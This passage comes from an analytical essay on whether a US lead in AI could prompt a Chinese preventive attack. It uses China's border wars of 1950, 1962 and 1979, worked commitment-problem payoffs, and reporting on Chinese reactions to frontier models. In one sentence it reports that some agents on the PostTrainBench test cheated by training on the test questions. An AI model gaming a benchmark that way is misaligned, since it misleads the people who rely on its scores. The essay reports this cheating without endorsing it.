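A rival would find it much harder to observe an unreleased model, an improvement in training methods, or the military value of either. For example, ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Ferguson's argument, on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to a group of large companies and the Linux Foundation, for defensive security work. Anthropic said that some of the model's hacking abilities had emerged from general improvements and had not been deliberately trained. A spy who had counted every chip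 in Anthropic's data centres would still not have known what the model could do. Chinese officers in 1962 could judge an Indian outpost from its position and garrison, but a data centre looks much the same whatever its computers are training.

Beijing learned about Mythos because Anthropic chose to talk about it. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs that ChinaTalk translated, warned that companies might stop offering their best models to the public, which would make it hard for rivals even to learn how those models worked. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that by late November American developers were hiding more of their models' reasoning and better protecting the models against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers.

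American analysts also worry that they might not see a Chinese breakthrough. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Chinese laboratories and ministries keep a powerful model to themselves, and outsiders hear only rumours of it.

Military value is the hardest part to judge. In August 2026 Chinese officials worried that the United States might use Mythos as a weapon, according to *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. The report also said that American officials had banned the federal government from using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over the company's insistence on safeguards for military use, and that Anthropic was challenging the ban in court. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably have concluded that Mythos added little to American power, that the ban would not last, or that American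 agencies had other models just as good.

### How China read the models of 2026

The first Chinese reactions to Mythos were mostly about business. ChinaTalk found slightly grudging respect in the technology press and few writers loudly doubting Anthropic's claims. One outlet defended the decision to withhold the model. A popular technology account studied the price and concluded that the most capable models might become more expensive. Founder Park compared Anthropic's plan to selling protection.

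Writers closer to the government treated the model as a matter of international politics. In June Li Yan, an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security, called it a "startling breakthrough". Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, thought that the breakthrough and the concentration of power in a few technology companies might intensify geopolitical competition. But Li was writing in English for foreign readers and presented China as a constructive force.

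By August, Bloomberg's unnamed sources were describing real anxiety in Beijing about Mythos and similar American models. Officials asked why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes, but they planned no immediate action against American developers. In case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies, they were drafting responses that included sanctions and placement on one of China's restricted-entity lists. These are trade-dispute measures, and Anthropic already did no business in China.

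The most authoritative statement came on 13 September from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in a journal run by China's internet regulator. Chen called AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers, according to Cowhig's translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

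Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thought the article showed that Beijing saw foreign models as an active threat and treated AI safety as a matter of rivalry. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, quotes him. He may be right about the rivalry, but Chen listed hacking second, after the concern that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and undermine the party's hold on China. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* reports that Chen also objected to countries that lead in AI imposing technology controls and monopolising standards. That objection comes closest to the fear of decline that the border-war comparison depends on, though Chen's proposed response was stronger regulation and faster Chinese development.

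Other official voices sounded more dismissive than afraid. The day before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slowing AI development while keeping China well behind. China's foreign ministry described his warning about China as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, described the proposal as a response to Chinese competition and said that American attempts to hold China back had failed. Amodei's proposal included continued chip restrictions, so Beijing had reason to reject it even if it expected to lose the race soon and might otherwise have welcomed an American slowdown.

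OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, should have been a clearer test, because the company's president, Greg Brockman, greeted it with "welcome to the AGI era". *GPT‑6 Astra登场，一场万亿估值的AI豪赌* (2026; roughly, "GPT-6 Astra arrives, an AI gamble on a trillion valuation"), on the Chinese finance portal 中金在线, treated the launch as a change of industry leader and a question for investors. Chinese officials seem to have said little about Astra in public. Ten days after the launch, Chen warned about two other American models, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, rather than Astra.

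These reactions suggest that Beijing saw American models as a new danger to its networks and political control, but they contain little sign that it thought the balance of power was about to shift permanently. Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders say in private, and Chinese officials had reason to restrain theirs before a summit in Washington that September.

### Whether Beijing believes in AGI

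Beijing's reaction would also depend on whether it recognised a breakthrough. Leaders who think of AI as a better kind of industrial software might miss the significance of an American announcement of AGI, or rightly ignore it.

Official policy mostly promotes wide use of AI. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 covers six areas, from scientific research to elderly care, and aims for adoption rates of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, has found that policy documents rarely mention AGI. Mentions are hard to count because the usual Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less dramatic idea. CNAS concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community is not guided by it as Silicon Valley's is, and may never be.

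Belief in AGI is easier to find among Chinese engineers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has called AGI the company's destination. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published a blog post that went viral. Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and expected AI to do this work at least as well within six months to a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a passage in which Liu asks readers to guess what society would become if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI forever. The border-war comparison assumes this fear of a permanent American lead, but Liu is an engineer, not a member of the Politburo.

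In January 2025, the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, published an article closer to strategic thinking, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. They distinguished AGI from AI that merely improves existing weapons, and reported an argument that AGI would favour attackers so heavily that striking first would become the best defence. They also warned that people have so little experience with AGI that they could easily overestimate an enemy's capabilities. Although Hu had designed the army's first large computer wargaming system, the article seems to have prompted little further public discussion of AGI in the Chinese military.

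An officer who believes that AGI rewards the first attacker, and who tends to overestimate the Americans, might recommend force on weak evidence. But Rong and Hu wrote to provoke discussion, and they presented overestimating the Americans as a mistake to avoid.

### When an uncertain threat is worth attacking

One argument is that hidden progress makes war less likely, because Beijing would not attack over a breakthrough it did not know about. This can be tested with the earlier example of the commitment problem, in which attacking now was worth 4 to the declining state. Peace was worth at most 1.9 if its rival was about to become much stronger, and at most 4.6 if nothing was going to change.

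Now suppose that the declining state does not know which is true, and believes that there is a probability r that the decline is coming. Waiting is then worth:

r × 1.9 + (1 − r) × 4.6 = 4.6 − 2.7r

Attacking is better when 4 is more than this, which means:

r > 0.6 / 2.7 ≈ 0.22

The state attacks if it thinks the chance of decline is above about 22 per cent. The threshold is well below one half because waiting when the rival is about to pull ahead loses the state 2.1, while attacking when it is not loses only 0.6. A more damaging war or a less reliable attack would raise the threshold, and both seem likely against the United States, so the figure is not an estimate of China's actual willingness to fight.

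The next table compares two states, one that must decide without knowing whether the decline is coming and one that finds out in time to act.

| Chance that decline is coming | The state cannot find out | The state finds out in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | It never attacks, and loses badly one time in ten | It attacks one time in ten, only when the decline is real |
| 50% | It always attacks, by mistake half the time | It attacks half the time, never by mistake |

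Hidden progress makes war less likely only while Beijing thinks a decisive American lead is improbable (the top row). That may describe 2026 quite well. But if Chinese leaders became much more convinced that such a lead was coming (the bottom row), the same secrecy could make an attack more likely.

Real leaders would struggle to tell which side of such a line they were on. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman observes that the most important judgements about uncertainty in international politics also tend to be the most subjective. He adds in *War and Chance* that no known method can reliably predict the outbreak of wars. An intelligence officer in Beijing might be unable to defend an estimate of 30 per cent against a colleague's estimate of 15, even though in this example the difference would decide between war and peace.

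*Peaceful Uncertainty*, a study of how shifts in power lead to war, gives some support to the more hopeful view. Standard models assume that states know when the balance of power will change. In its model, states instead estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but earlier models predicted too many. This seems most reassuring if AI improves steadily, since each release then helps Beijing predict the next. Past capabilities would be a poor guide after a sudden jump.

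### Hidden projects and the Iraq War

A government often chooses to build up its strength, and may choose differently if others are watching. The calculation so far has taken the rival's growing strength as given. In *Known Unknowns*, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, while most theories of preventive war focus on economic growth.

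Debs and Monteiro's model predicts peace when a rival can see the investment perfectly. The government expects that it would be attacked before the project produced results, so it does not start building. When the rival cannot see the investment, the government is tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that anyone is building. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming.

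In the example, if war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 1, building openly and provoking an attack gives it 5 − 1 = 4. If it doesn't build, it keeps the peace and can get as much as 6, leaving its rival with 4, the same as the rival would get by fighting. Building in secret without being caught is worth about 8. The state is therefore tempted to build unless it expects to be caught.

Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The United States could not be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it was strong enough to expect an easy victory. American inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme. In their view, the Bush administration did not need good evidence to attack, because it considered the risk of leaving Iraq alone too great.

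Iraq is an imperfect example of uncertainty leading to war, because information was improving when the United States invaded. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The political scientist David Lake has argued that the Bush administration also failed to think seriously about what the war would cost. Uncertainty made the mistake possible, but wishful thinking and a prior determination to remove Saddam Hussein may have mattered as much.

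American AI also doesn't fit the model well, because companies build it mainly to sell. They would have commercial reasons to continue even if Beijing threatened to attack, so AI is partly like economic growth and partly like an arms programme. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* describes large, rapid shifts caused by growth as rare, so AI might be an exception.

Making AI more transparent would not deter a company's project if Washington could not or would not stop it, even if Beijing could see everything. Beijing would only see its own decline more clearly. Transparency reduces the risk of war most reliably if it reassures Beijing that no decisive project exists, or if Washington is prepared to stop one that does.

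### Why AI may be easier to watch than it seems

The capabilities of American AI models have not been fully secret so far. Chinese developers have eagerly used GPT-6 Astra to extract its capabilities, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs*. Engineers who question a model thousands of times to do this also learn a lot about what it can do. Independent testers publish scores for leading American and Chinese models, so anyone in Beijing can follow the measured gap between them.

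Companies also leak. In March 2026, according to an article that ChinaTalk translated, Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files from its programming tool. Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic project despite wartime secrecy, and AI companies have to protect their secrets while hiring quickly and serving customers around the world. Beijing could learn about an unreleased model from a well-placed source inside a company long before it could detect one by satellite.

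American developers have reason to publicise their progress, since they need investors, customers and allies in Washington. In May Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) stated that AI would soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. Governments also reveal information about AI progress. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing two of its most advanced models to foreign entities anywhere, which showed other countries that Washington considered the models sensitive.

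Beijing may not need to see inside a laboratory if it mainly cares about what the United States does with AI. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubted it could keep control of frontier models, it might try to obstruct American efforts to turn theirs into real-world advantage. New weapons, faster factories and better codebreaking would eventually become visible, although codebreaking might stay secret for years, as it did in the Second World War.

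More information would not necessarily produce an accurate judgement. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes Americans who keep saying that China is catching up or even winning, although tests have consistently put Chinese models behind. She thinks they confuse ambitions with achievements and seize on evidence that confirms what they already fear. Chinese leaders could make the same mistake about the United States. They could also dismiss accurate warnings as salesmanship. The Global Times attributed Amodei's warnings to commercial interests, according to *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră". Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*, Antena 3's Romanian account of a Financial Times report.

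Beijing probably knows a fair amount about the resources behind American AI and a lot about released models. It is likely to know much less about the newest unreleased models and their military uses. It would therefore see a slow American advance fairly clearly, but it might miss a sudden one inside a single company, which is the kind that would matter most for a preventive attack.

### Evidence that would settle the question

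The best test would come when an American company revealed a powerful model it had kept secret for months. If Chinese officials had already changed their warnings, cyber defences or spending in ways that matched the model's capabilities, Beijing could probably detect secret progress in American laboratories after all. If they reacted only after the announcement, it probably could not.

The new AI dialogue could also provide evidence. If Chinese negotiators pressed for advance notice of large training runs, or for information about unreleased models, that would show they worried about AI advances they could not see. Indifference would be harder to interpret, because they might have good spies or might not believe a decisive breakthrough was possible.

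False alarms would be the most useful evidence about the danger of a mistaken attack. Brockman's announcement of the AGI era was a mild test, and the Chinese military did not visibly respond. An American claim of superintelligence that later proved exaggerated would be a stronger test. If China raised its military alert before anyone had checked the claim, uncertainty would look much more dangerous than it did in 2026.

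## How fast the balance would shift, and whether it could shift back

After South Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, Mao had less than three weeks to decide whether to fight. Chinese troops crossed the Yalu on October 19, the day Pyongyang fell. Enemy movements and the weather also limited how long China could wait in 1962 and 1979. An American lead in AI might not impose such a limit, which would give Beijing more time to find an alternative to force.

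### Deadlines in the border wars

In mid-October, Mao planned for Chinese troops to dig in across the mountains north of Pyongyang, which they could do only if they got there before the Americans. Once an American army reached the Yalu, China would have to guard hundreds of kilometres of river beside Manchuria, its main industrial region. Zhou Enlai told a meeting in Beijing on 24 October that this would tie down troops year after year, with no way of knowing when the enemy might come.

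In the Himalayas, China had to attack India before winter. Monsoon rains last until about September in the east, and snow closes many of the high passes by December. China attacked on 20 October 1962 and began pulling back on 1 December. If it had not attacked that autumn, it would probably have had to wait until the following year, when India might have had more posts and better roads to supply them. In 1979, Chinese planners wanted to attack Vietnam before the rains came in April, but late enough in the winter that Soviet troops could not count on crossing frozen rivers into China.

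Delay was damaging because ground is hard to win back once an enemy has settled on it. Soldiers who hold a hill for a few months can build bunkers, lay mines and store food. Seoul changed hands four times in the first nine months of the Korean War, while the armies were still on the move. After both sides dug in during 1951, two more years of fighting barely moved the front.

Unlike a border war, AI development has no winter deadline, so if China falls behind this year, the season won't stop it from catching up next year. American chip restrictions do take effect on set dates, but Chinese companies have usually responded by stockpiling chips beforehand. The nearest equivalent to an American army reaching the Yalu would be the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk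 of an AI Race*, doubt that either superpower would go to war over a technology that still looks theoretical. They think a government would be much more likely to risk war if a rival's leading systems were evidently undergoing such an explosion.

"Evidently" is a demanding condition. Mao could follow the American advance on a map, whereas an intelligence explosion might begin as a few months of unusually fast progress inside one company. By the time Beijing was sure that one was under way, an attack might come too late to make a difference.

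### How a small lead could last

The argument that a lead would last starts with AI's ability to speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues describe gains in software, chip quality and chip production, each of which could speed up the others. Better software could run in existing data centres almost at once, but a new chip factory takes years to build. The software gains might therefore be complete before a rival had time to respond.

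*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 study of controls built into AI chips, adds that an early lead could bring advantages in other technologies. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) allow that a small American head start might grow into a much larger one. Some people in the industry, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, go further and claim that the leader could at some point make its advantage permanent, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

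These claims combine two measures of a lead, time and capability, that are easy to confuse. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, six months behind. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every six months, American systems are twice as capable as Chinese ones. If automated research then shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lag makes American systems 64 times as capable. China still reaches each level six months after the United States did, so faster progress makes the gap more dangerous but doesn't prolong it.

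The lead would become permanent only if something kept China from catching up. The United States might have so many more chips that China progressed more slowly at every stage, or it might use its temporary superiority to disable Chinese computers or build weapons that China could not counter. A defender of the border-war comparison has to show that Chinese leaders would expect one of these outcomes, not just that they would see China falling behind.

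*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to build AGI, assumes that the winner's lead is permanent. It also assumes that the first country to build AGI that does what its makers want dominates the other in every domain, and that coming second is worth roughly nothing. The model is useful for working out what would follow from these assumptions, but it cannot show that they are true.

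### How a lead could disappear

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make a less drastic assumption. In their model, the country that develops AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller but still positive benefit B as the technology spreads. The country that comes second therefore gets A − B less. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous the race is is about the size of B. A government might take great risks to avoid coming second if B is close to zero, but attacking the leader makes little sense if second place brings most of the benefits a year later.

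Espionage would raise B, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think it could make any advantage short-lived. A stolen copy of the model weights would save the thief the entire cost of training, but the thief would still need chips to run the model. China is short of chips, so a theft might give it the best American system but only a fraction of the copies that American companies could run.

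An AI advance also has to go through procurement and production before it changes the military balance. A model might design a better missile in an afternoon, but people still have to test it and build thousands of them. These delays slow the leader as well as the follower, which gives the follower time to react. Cyber weapons are an exception because they don't have to be manufactured.

Beijing might also expect to offset an American lead by other means. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries could see an American advantage as temporary because they hope to catch up in AI or gain a strategic advantage elsewhere. China already makes far more ships and drones than the United States, for example, and may expect them to matter for longer than a better AI model would.

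### What the measurements say

Measurements so far fit the catch-up account better. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best open-weight models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The open-weight figure is relevant to China because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

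Both estimates predate the strongest American models of 2026, so the gap may have changed. They also leave out unreleased models. Distillation could make the gap look smaller than it is, because a distilled model can score well on familiar tests but do worse on unfamiliar work.

It is harder to say how far AI already automates AI research. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may have begun, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering. They cite PostTrainBench, a test published in March 2026 in which agents had ten hours and one advanced chip to turn a raw language model into a useful one. The best agent's models averaged about 23 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 51 per cent for the original developers' own versions. An agent beat the developers on one narrower task. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions.

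Newer agents are considerably stronger. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work Claude leads is also a poor measure of how much faster the research goes. If the remaining human tasks are the slow ones, automating a quarter of the work might hardly shorten the time between models.

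The change from February to August is still the best reason to distrust the historical lag. China has stayed within several months of the leaders while people did nearly all the research on both sides, and nobody knows whether it could keep up with a company whose research no longer depended on people. Chinese companies would presumably use AI for research too, but they would have fewer chips to run it on.

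### When a gradual shift keeps the peace

In the earlier example of the commitment problem, the share the declining state could claim fell from 0.5 to 0.2 all at once. The state attacked because attacking was worth 4 and peace was worth at most 1.9.

Now let the fall come in six equal steps of 0.05. If the state waits one period it can still claim 0.45, so fighting then would be worth 0.45/(1 − 0.9) − 1 = 3.5. The best peaceful offer today is therefore:

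1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15

This is more than 4, so the state waits. The same comparison comes out in favour of peace at every later step.

| Share the state can claim now | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.15 |
| 0.45 | 3.5 | 3.70 |
| 0.40 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| 0.35 | 2.5 | 2.80 |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.35 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.90 |

By the end, the state has lost as much bargaining strength as it would have in a single fall, but fighting was never the better choice. A decline in five steps would also be slow enough to prevent an attack. With four steps, the state could expect at most about 3.93 from peace at the start, so it would attack.

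A gradual decline is not enough by itself to keep the peace, because the figures in the right-hand column depend on a generous rival. In the first period, the rising state has to give the declining state at least 85 per cent of the stake to prevent war (4 − 0.9 × 3.5 = 0.85), and in the last period before the fall is complete it still has to give 60 per cent. If it offered only an even split at the start, peace would be worth 0.5 + 3.15 = 3.65 to the declining state, which would fight. The United States has been restricting China's access to chips while American AI improves, which is close to the opposite of what the example requires.

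The 1962 war is another reason for caution. India also advanced gradually, taking only a small piece of ground with each new post, and China attacked anyway. Chinese leaders seem to have judged the posts as a single campaign. India was offering no compensation for them, and winter was approaching. Chinese leaders could treat a succession of American models the same way, especially if each one came with new chip restrictions.

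But Mazarr argues that there is no clear threshold of AI progress at which a rival would launch an attack. A leader who holds back after one release will find it hard to explain why the next, slightly better release is worth a war. A slow shift also prolongs the guessing that Kreps warned about in Perry World House's collection. In the worked example, a fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one, but the example assumes that both states know exactly how quickly the balance is changing.

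### When the balance shifts back

Suppose instead that the whole fall comes at once but is temporary. The declining state drops to 0.2 for two periods and then returns to 0.5, perhaps because it has stolen or rebuilt what its rival has. While it is weak it receives 0.1 per period, the rate it would have received in the original example, where everything it could expect from the fall onwards was worth 1. After the recovery its position is worth 4 again. The best that peace can offer is then:

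1 + 0.9 × [0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 4)] ≈ 4.09

The state waits, but waiting is only slightly better than attacking. If the weakness lasts three periods instead of two, peace is worth about 3.87 and attacking is better. The state might also attack if the rival knew it would rather wait for its recovery than fight, because the rival could then give it nothing while it was weak. Peace would be worth about 3.92 in the two-period case, and the state would attack at the start.

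If each period is a year, a seven-month American lead in models is shorter than one period, but the balance of power could take longer to recover. After seven months, China would have the models the Americans had at the start, and the Americans would have moved on to better ones. For the balance to recover as it does in the example, something else must also be true. For instance, better AI might add little military power beyond some point, or a Chinese system might be good enough to protect China without being the best.

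There is also a difficulty on the other side. A country whose advantage is about to disappear has a commitment problem of its own. In the last period of its lead, the stronger state in the example could claim 0.8 of the stake by fighting. If war costs it 1 as well, an attack is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) − 1 = 7. If it lets its rival recover, the most it can expect is the whole stake now and 6 afterwards, since the rival will be in a position to insist on 4 of the total of 10:

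1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4

So the leader attacks. If the weaker state foresees this, it can no longer count on recovering, so its expected value from waiting falls back to 1.9, as in the original example, and it does better to strike first. Catching up reduces the danger of war only if the leader is willing to let the weaker state catch up. If war were somewhat more damaging, the leader would have no incentive to attack. For example, if each side lost 1.4 by fighting, the leader would get 6.6 by attacking and could get as much as 6.76 by waiting.

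### Who would be more likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), two RAND researchers, reached a similar conclusion about the leader without these numbers. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (published by RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*), examines whether progress towards AGI could tempt states into preventive war. Their answer depends on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Each variable has a rough counterpart in the worked example, although the pairing is a reconstruction.

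| Variable | Counterpart in the worked example |
| --- | --- |
| The kind of shift in power that leaders expect | The fall from 0.5 to 0.2, its speed and how long it lasts |
| How well preventive action would work | An attack freezes the balance where it stands |
| What preventive action would cost | The 1 that the attacker loses by fighting |
| Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable | The stronger rival always takes as much as it can without a war |

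The example assumes the last of these, which makes it gloomier than many real cases. When the United States overtook Britain around 1900, British leaders saw the shift coming but did not fight to stop it, partly because they did not expect the Americans to attack them. In RAND's account, leaders can feel threatened even without expecting an invasion, for example if they fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands.

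Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because rivals can hope to catch up. Clark observes that the outcome depends partly on what leaders believe about AI. He sees an uncomfortable choice for government advisers, since convincing leaders that AGI will be powerful could also make an attack more likely. Clark has an interest here, because his company has been telling governments for years that powerful AI is close.

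Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for preventive military action and conclude that war is unlikely. They also think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

That finding fits poorly with the border-war comparison, in which China attacks because it is falling behind. If the United States reached AGI first, Burdette and Demelash's reasoning suggests watching Washington for signs of an attack at least as closely as Beijing. A country that already has AGI has seen what it can do, while its rival has to act on a forecast. The monopolist may also be able to use AGI in the attack, which could reduce its losses and make success more likely. American analysts have discussed attacks even without a monopoly to protect. The CNAS study says Washington should consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China came close to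 AGI first.

Some historical evidence points the other way. Some Americans urged Truman to attack the Soviet Union before the US lost its atomic monopoly, and he did not. There have been no AGI monopolies to study, so Burdette and Demelash's ranking is a judgement based on comparing scenarios, but it does agree with the arithmetic of the temporary lead.

### Promises that only have to last a while

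A country leading in AI that wanted to avoid war could try to convince its rival that it would not exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They address the fear that Washington would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely, and would use it to threaten another country's survival.

They see two obstacles. A promise that is costly to break today may look cheap once AI has made the country vastly richer and stronger. And the government that makes the promise may later change its mind, or lose office to one that never agreed with it. In their model, c is what a preventive war would cost the weaker state, V is what it would lose if the stronger state turned on it, and p is the probability that a restrained government becomes aggressive. The weaker state holds back only if:

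p ≤ c/V

The length of the lead matters here too. Suppose c is 1 and V is 4, so the weaker state will tolerate a 25 per cent chance of betrayal. If a restrained government has a 10 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the total risk is 10 per cent after one year, 19 per cent after two and about 27 per cent after three. With these invented numbers, an American promise could keep the peace through a two-year lead but not a three-year one. A four-year lead would certainly include a presidential election.

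Patell and Guest draw the hopeful half of this conclusion themselves. If Beijing expects the American advantage to be temporary, the promise needs to hold only until the situation changes. Beijing may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is close to one or would want to use it against China. Each of these doubts reduces how much reassurance Beijing needs.

The study of controls built into AI chips discusses two kinds of assurance that hardware might support. States could guarantee that AI development would not greatly change the balance of power between them. Or they could accept that the balance might change but guarantee that nobody's AI would threaten another state's sovereignty, for example by undermining its nuclear deterrent. In the worked example, the first guarantee would keep 0.5 from falling to 0.2, and the second would limit what the rival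 could take after the fall. Washington would probably find the sovereignty guarantee easier to accept, since it could keep its lead, but Beijing would have more reason to doubt it.

### How much time leaders think they have

Leaders would have to act on an estimate of how long they had, and RAND has observed people trying to make one in an exercise called Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. The players, again acting as senior American officials, first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted direct help from the government.

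The players had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Players who expected a major advantage from being first favoured an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that would help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

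Other players cared more about AI safety and were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. In both groups, players who accepted the same facts could disagree about the deadline because the facts did not include one, whereas Chinese commanders in 1962 easily agreed on when the passes would close.

Two Moonshots is weak evidence about Beijing. The players were advising an American president, the game was run only six times, and the 12-month deadline was part of the scenario. But it suggests how a crisis over AI could come to have a deadline without anything like winter to set one. An intelligence report that names a date, or a company's announcement that it has reached AGI, might make officials feel they had to act before checking whether the claim was true. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first would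 bring a lasting advantage, but no government is known to have a reliable way of doing that.

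## What there would be to attack

A deadline gives leaders a reason to hurry, but they also need something worth attacking. In 1962 Chinese commanders could locate their targets on a map. An attacker could destroy some of what makes up an American lead in AI, such as data centres, but copied files and engineers' knowledge would survive the loss of any building.

### What force won in the border wars

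In Korea, Chinese troops drove the United Nations forces out of most of the North by the end of 1950, and the 1953 armistice left a Communist state between the Americans and the Yalu. In the western Himalayas, Chinese troops overran Indian posts on disputed land, which China has held ever since. Both gains lasted because Chinese or North Korean troops occupied the territory afterwards.

China also chose when the war with India ended. On 24 October 1962, four days into the fighting, Zhou Enlai proposed that both armies pull back 20 kilometres. Nehru refused, and China attacked again in mid-November. On 21 November it announced a unilateral ceasefire and withdrawal. India never formally accepted the terms, but its army was too weak to contest them. China could safely leave because that army would take years to recover. India did rebuild it on a much larger scale, so the victory also left China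 with a stronger neighbour.

In 1979 China used force mostly to send a message. Its troops captured several towns in northern Vietnam. Beijing then declared its aims achieved, and the troops blew up bridges, mines and factories as they left. China ended the invasion when it chose to, but Vietnam stayed in Cambodia, and the two armies kept clashing along the border through most of the 1980s.

An attack on American AI would be more like those demolitions than like the capture of the Himalayan posts. China could not occupy a data centre in Texas, so it would have to do its damage from a distance, and the Americans would decide how much to rebuild.

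### What an attacker could and could not destroy

A finished model is the hardest thing to destroy, because its developer can keep copies of the weights in several places. Developers also save copies of an unfinished model during training. A company that lost a data centre could resume training from the last saved copy if it had another cluster of chips that was large enough. Its engineers would still know which methods had worked, much as Iraq still had its scientists after the raid on Osirak.

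The machines are a better target. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point says training can take more than 100,000 specialised chips, and a single run could need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Hendrycks and Khoja add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that data centres this large give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

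An attack would therefore achieve most before a training run ended. But Beijing might not recognise a breakthrough until an American company announced it, and by then the company would have copies of the trained model. An attack then could still limit how many copies the Americans ran, since each one needs chips. That might matter a good deal if the American advantage came from running millions of copies at once, but very little if a few copies were enough to design a decisive weapon.

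People also disagree about how many targets there are. Mazarr writes of hundreds in each country and thinks neither side could hit them all without nuclear weapons, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja stress how few companies could protect a frontier project. Both views may be right, because the number depends on the attacker's aim. Interrupting one company's training run might require disabling a single site. Holding back the whole American programme would require disabling every site that could take over the work, including its competitors' sites.

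### Data centres under fire

In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate military attack on private companies' data centres. The strikes started fires, damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply.

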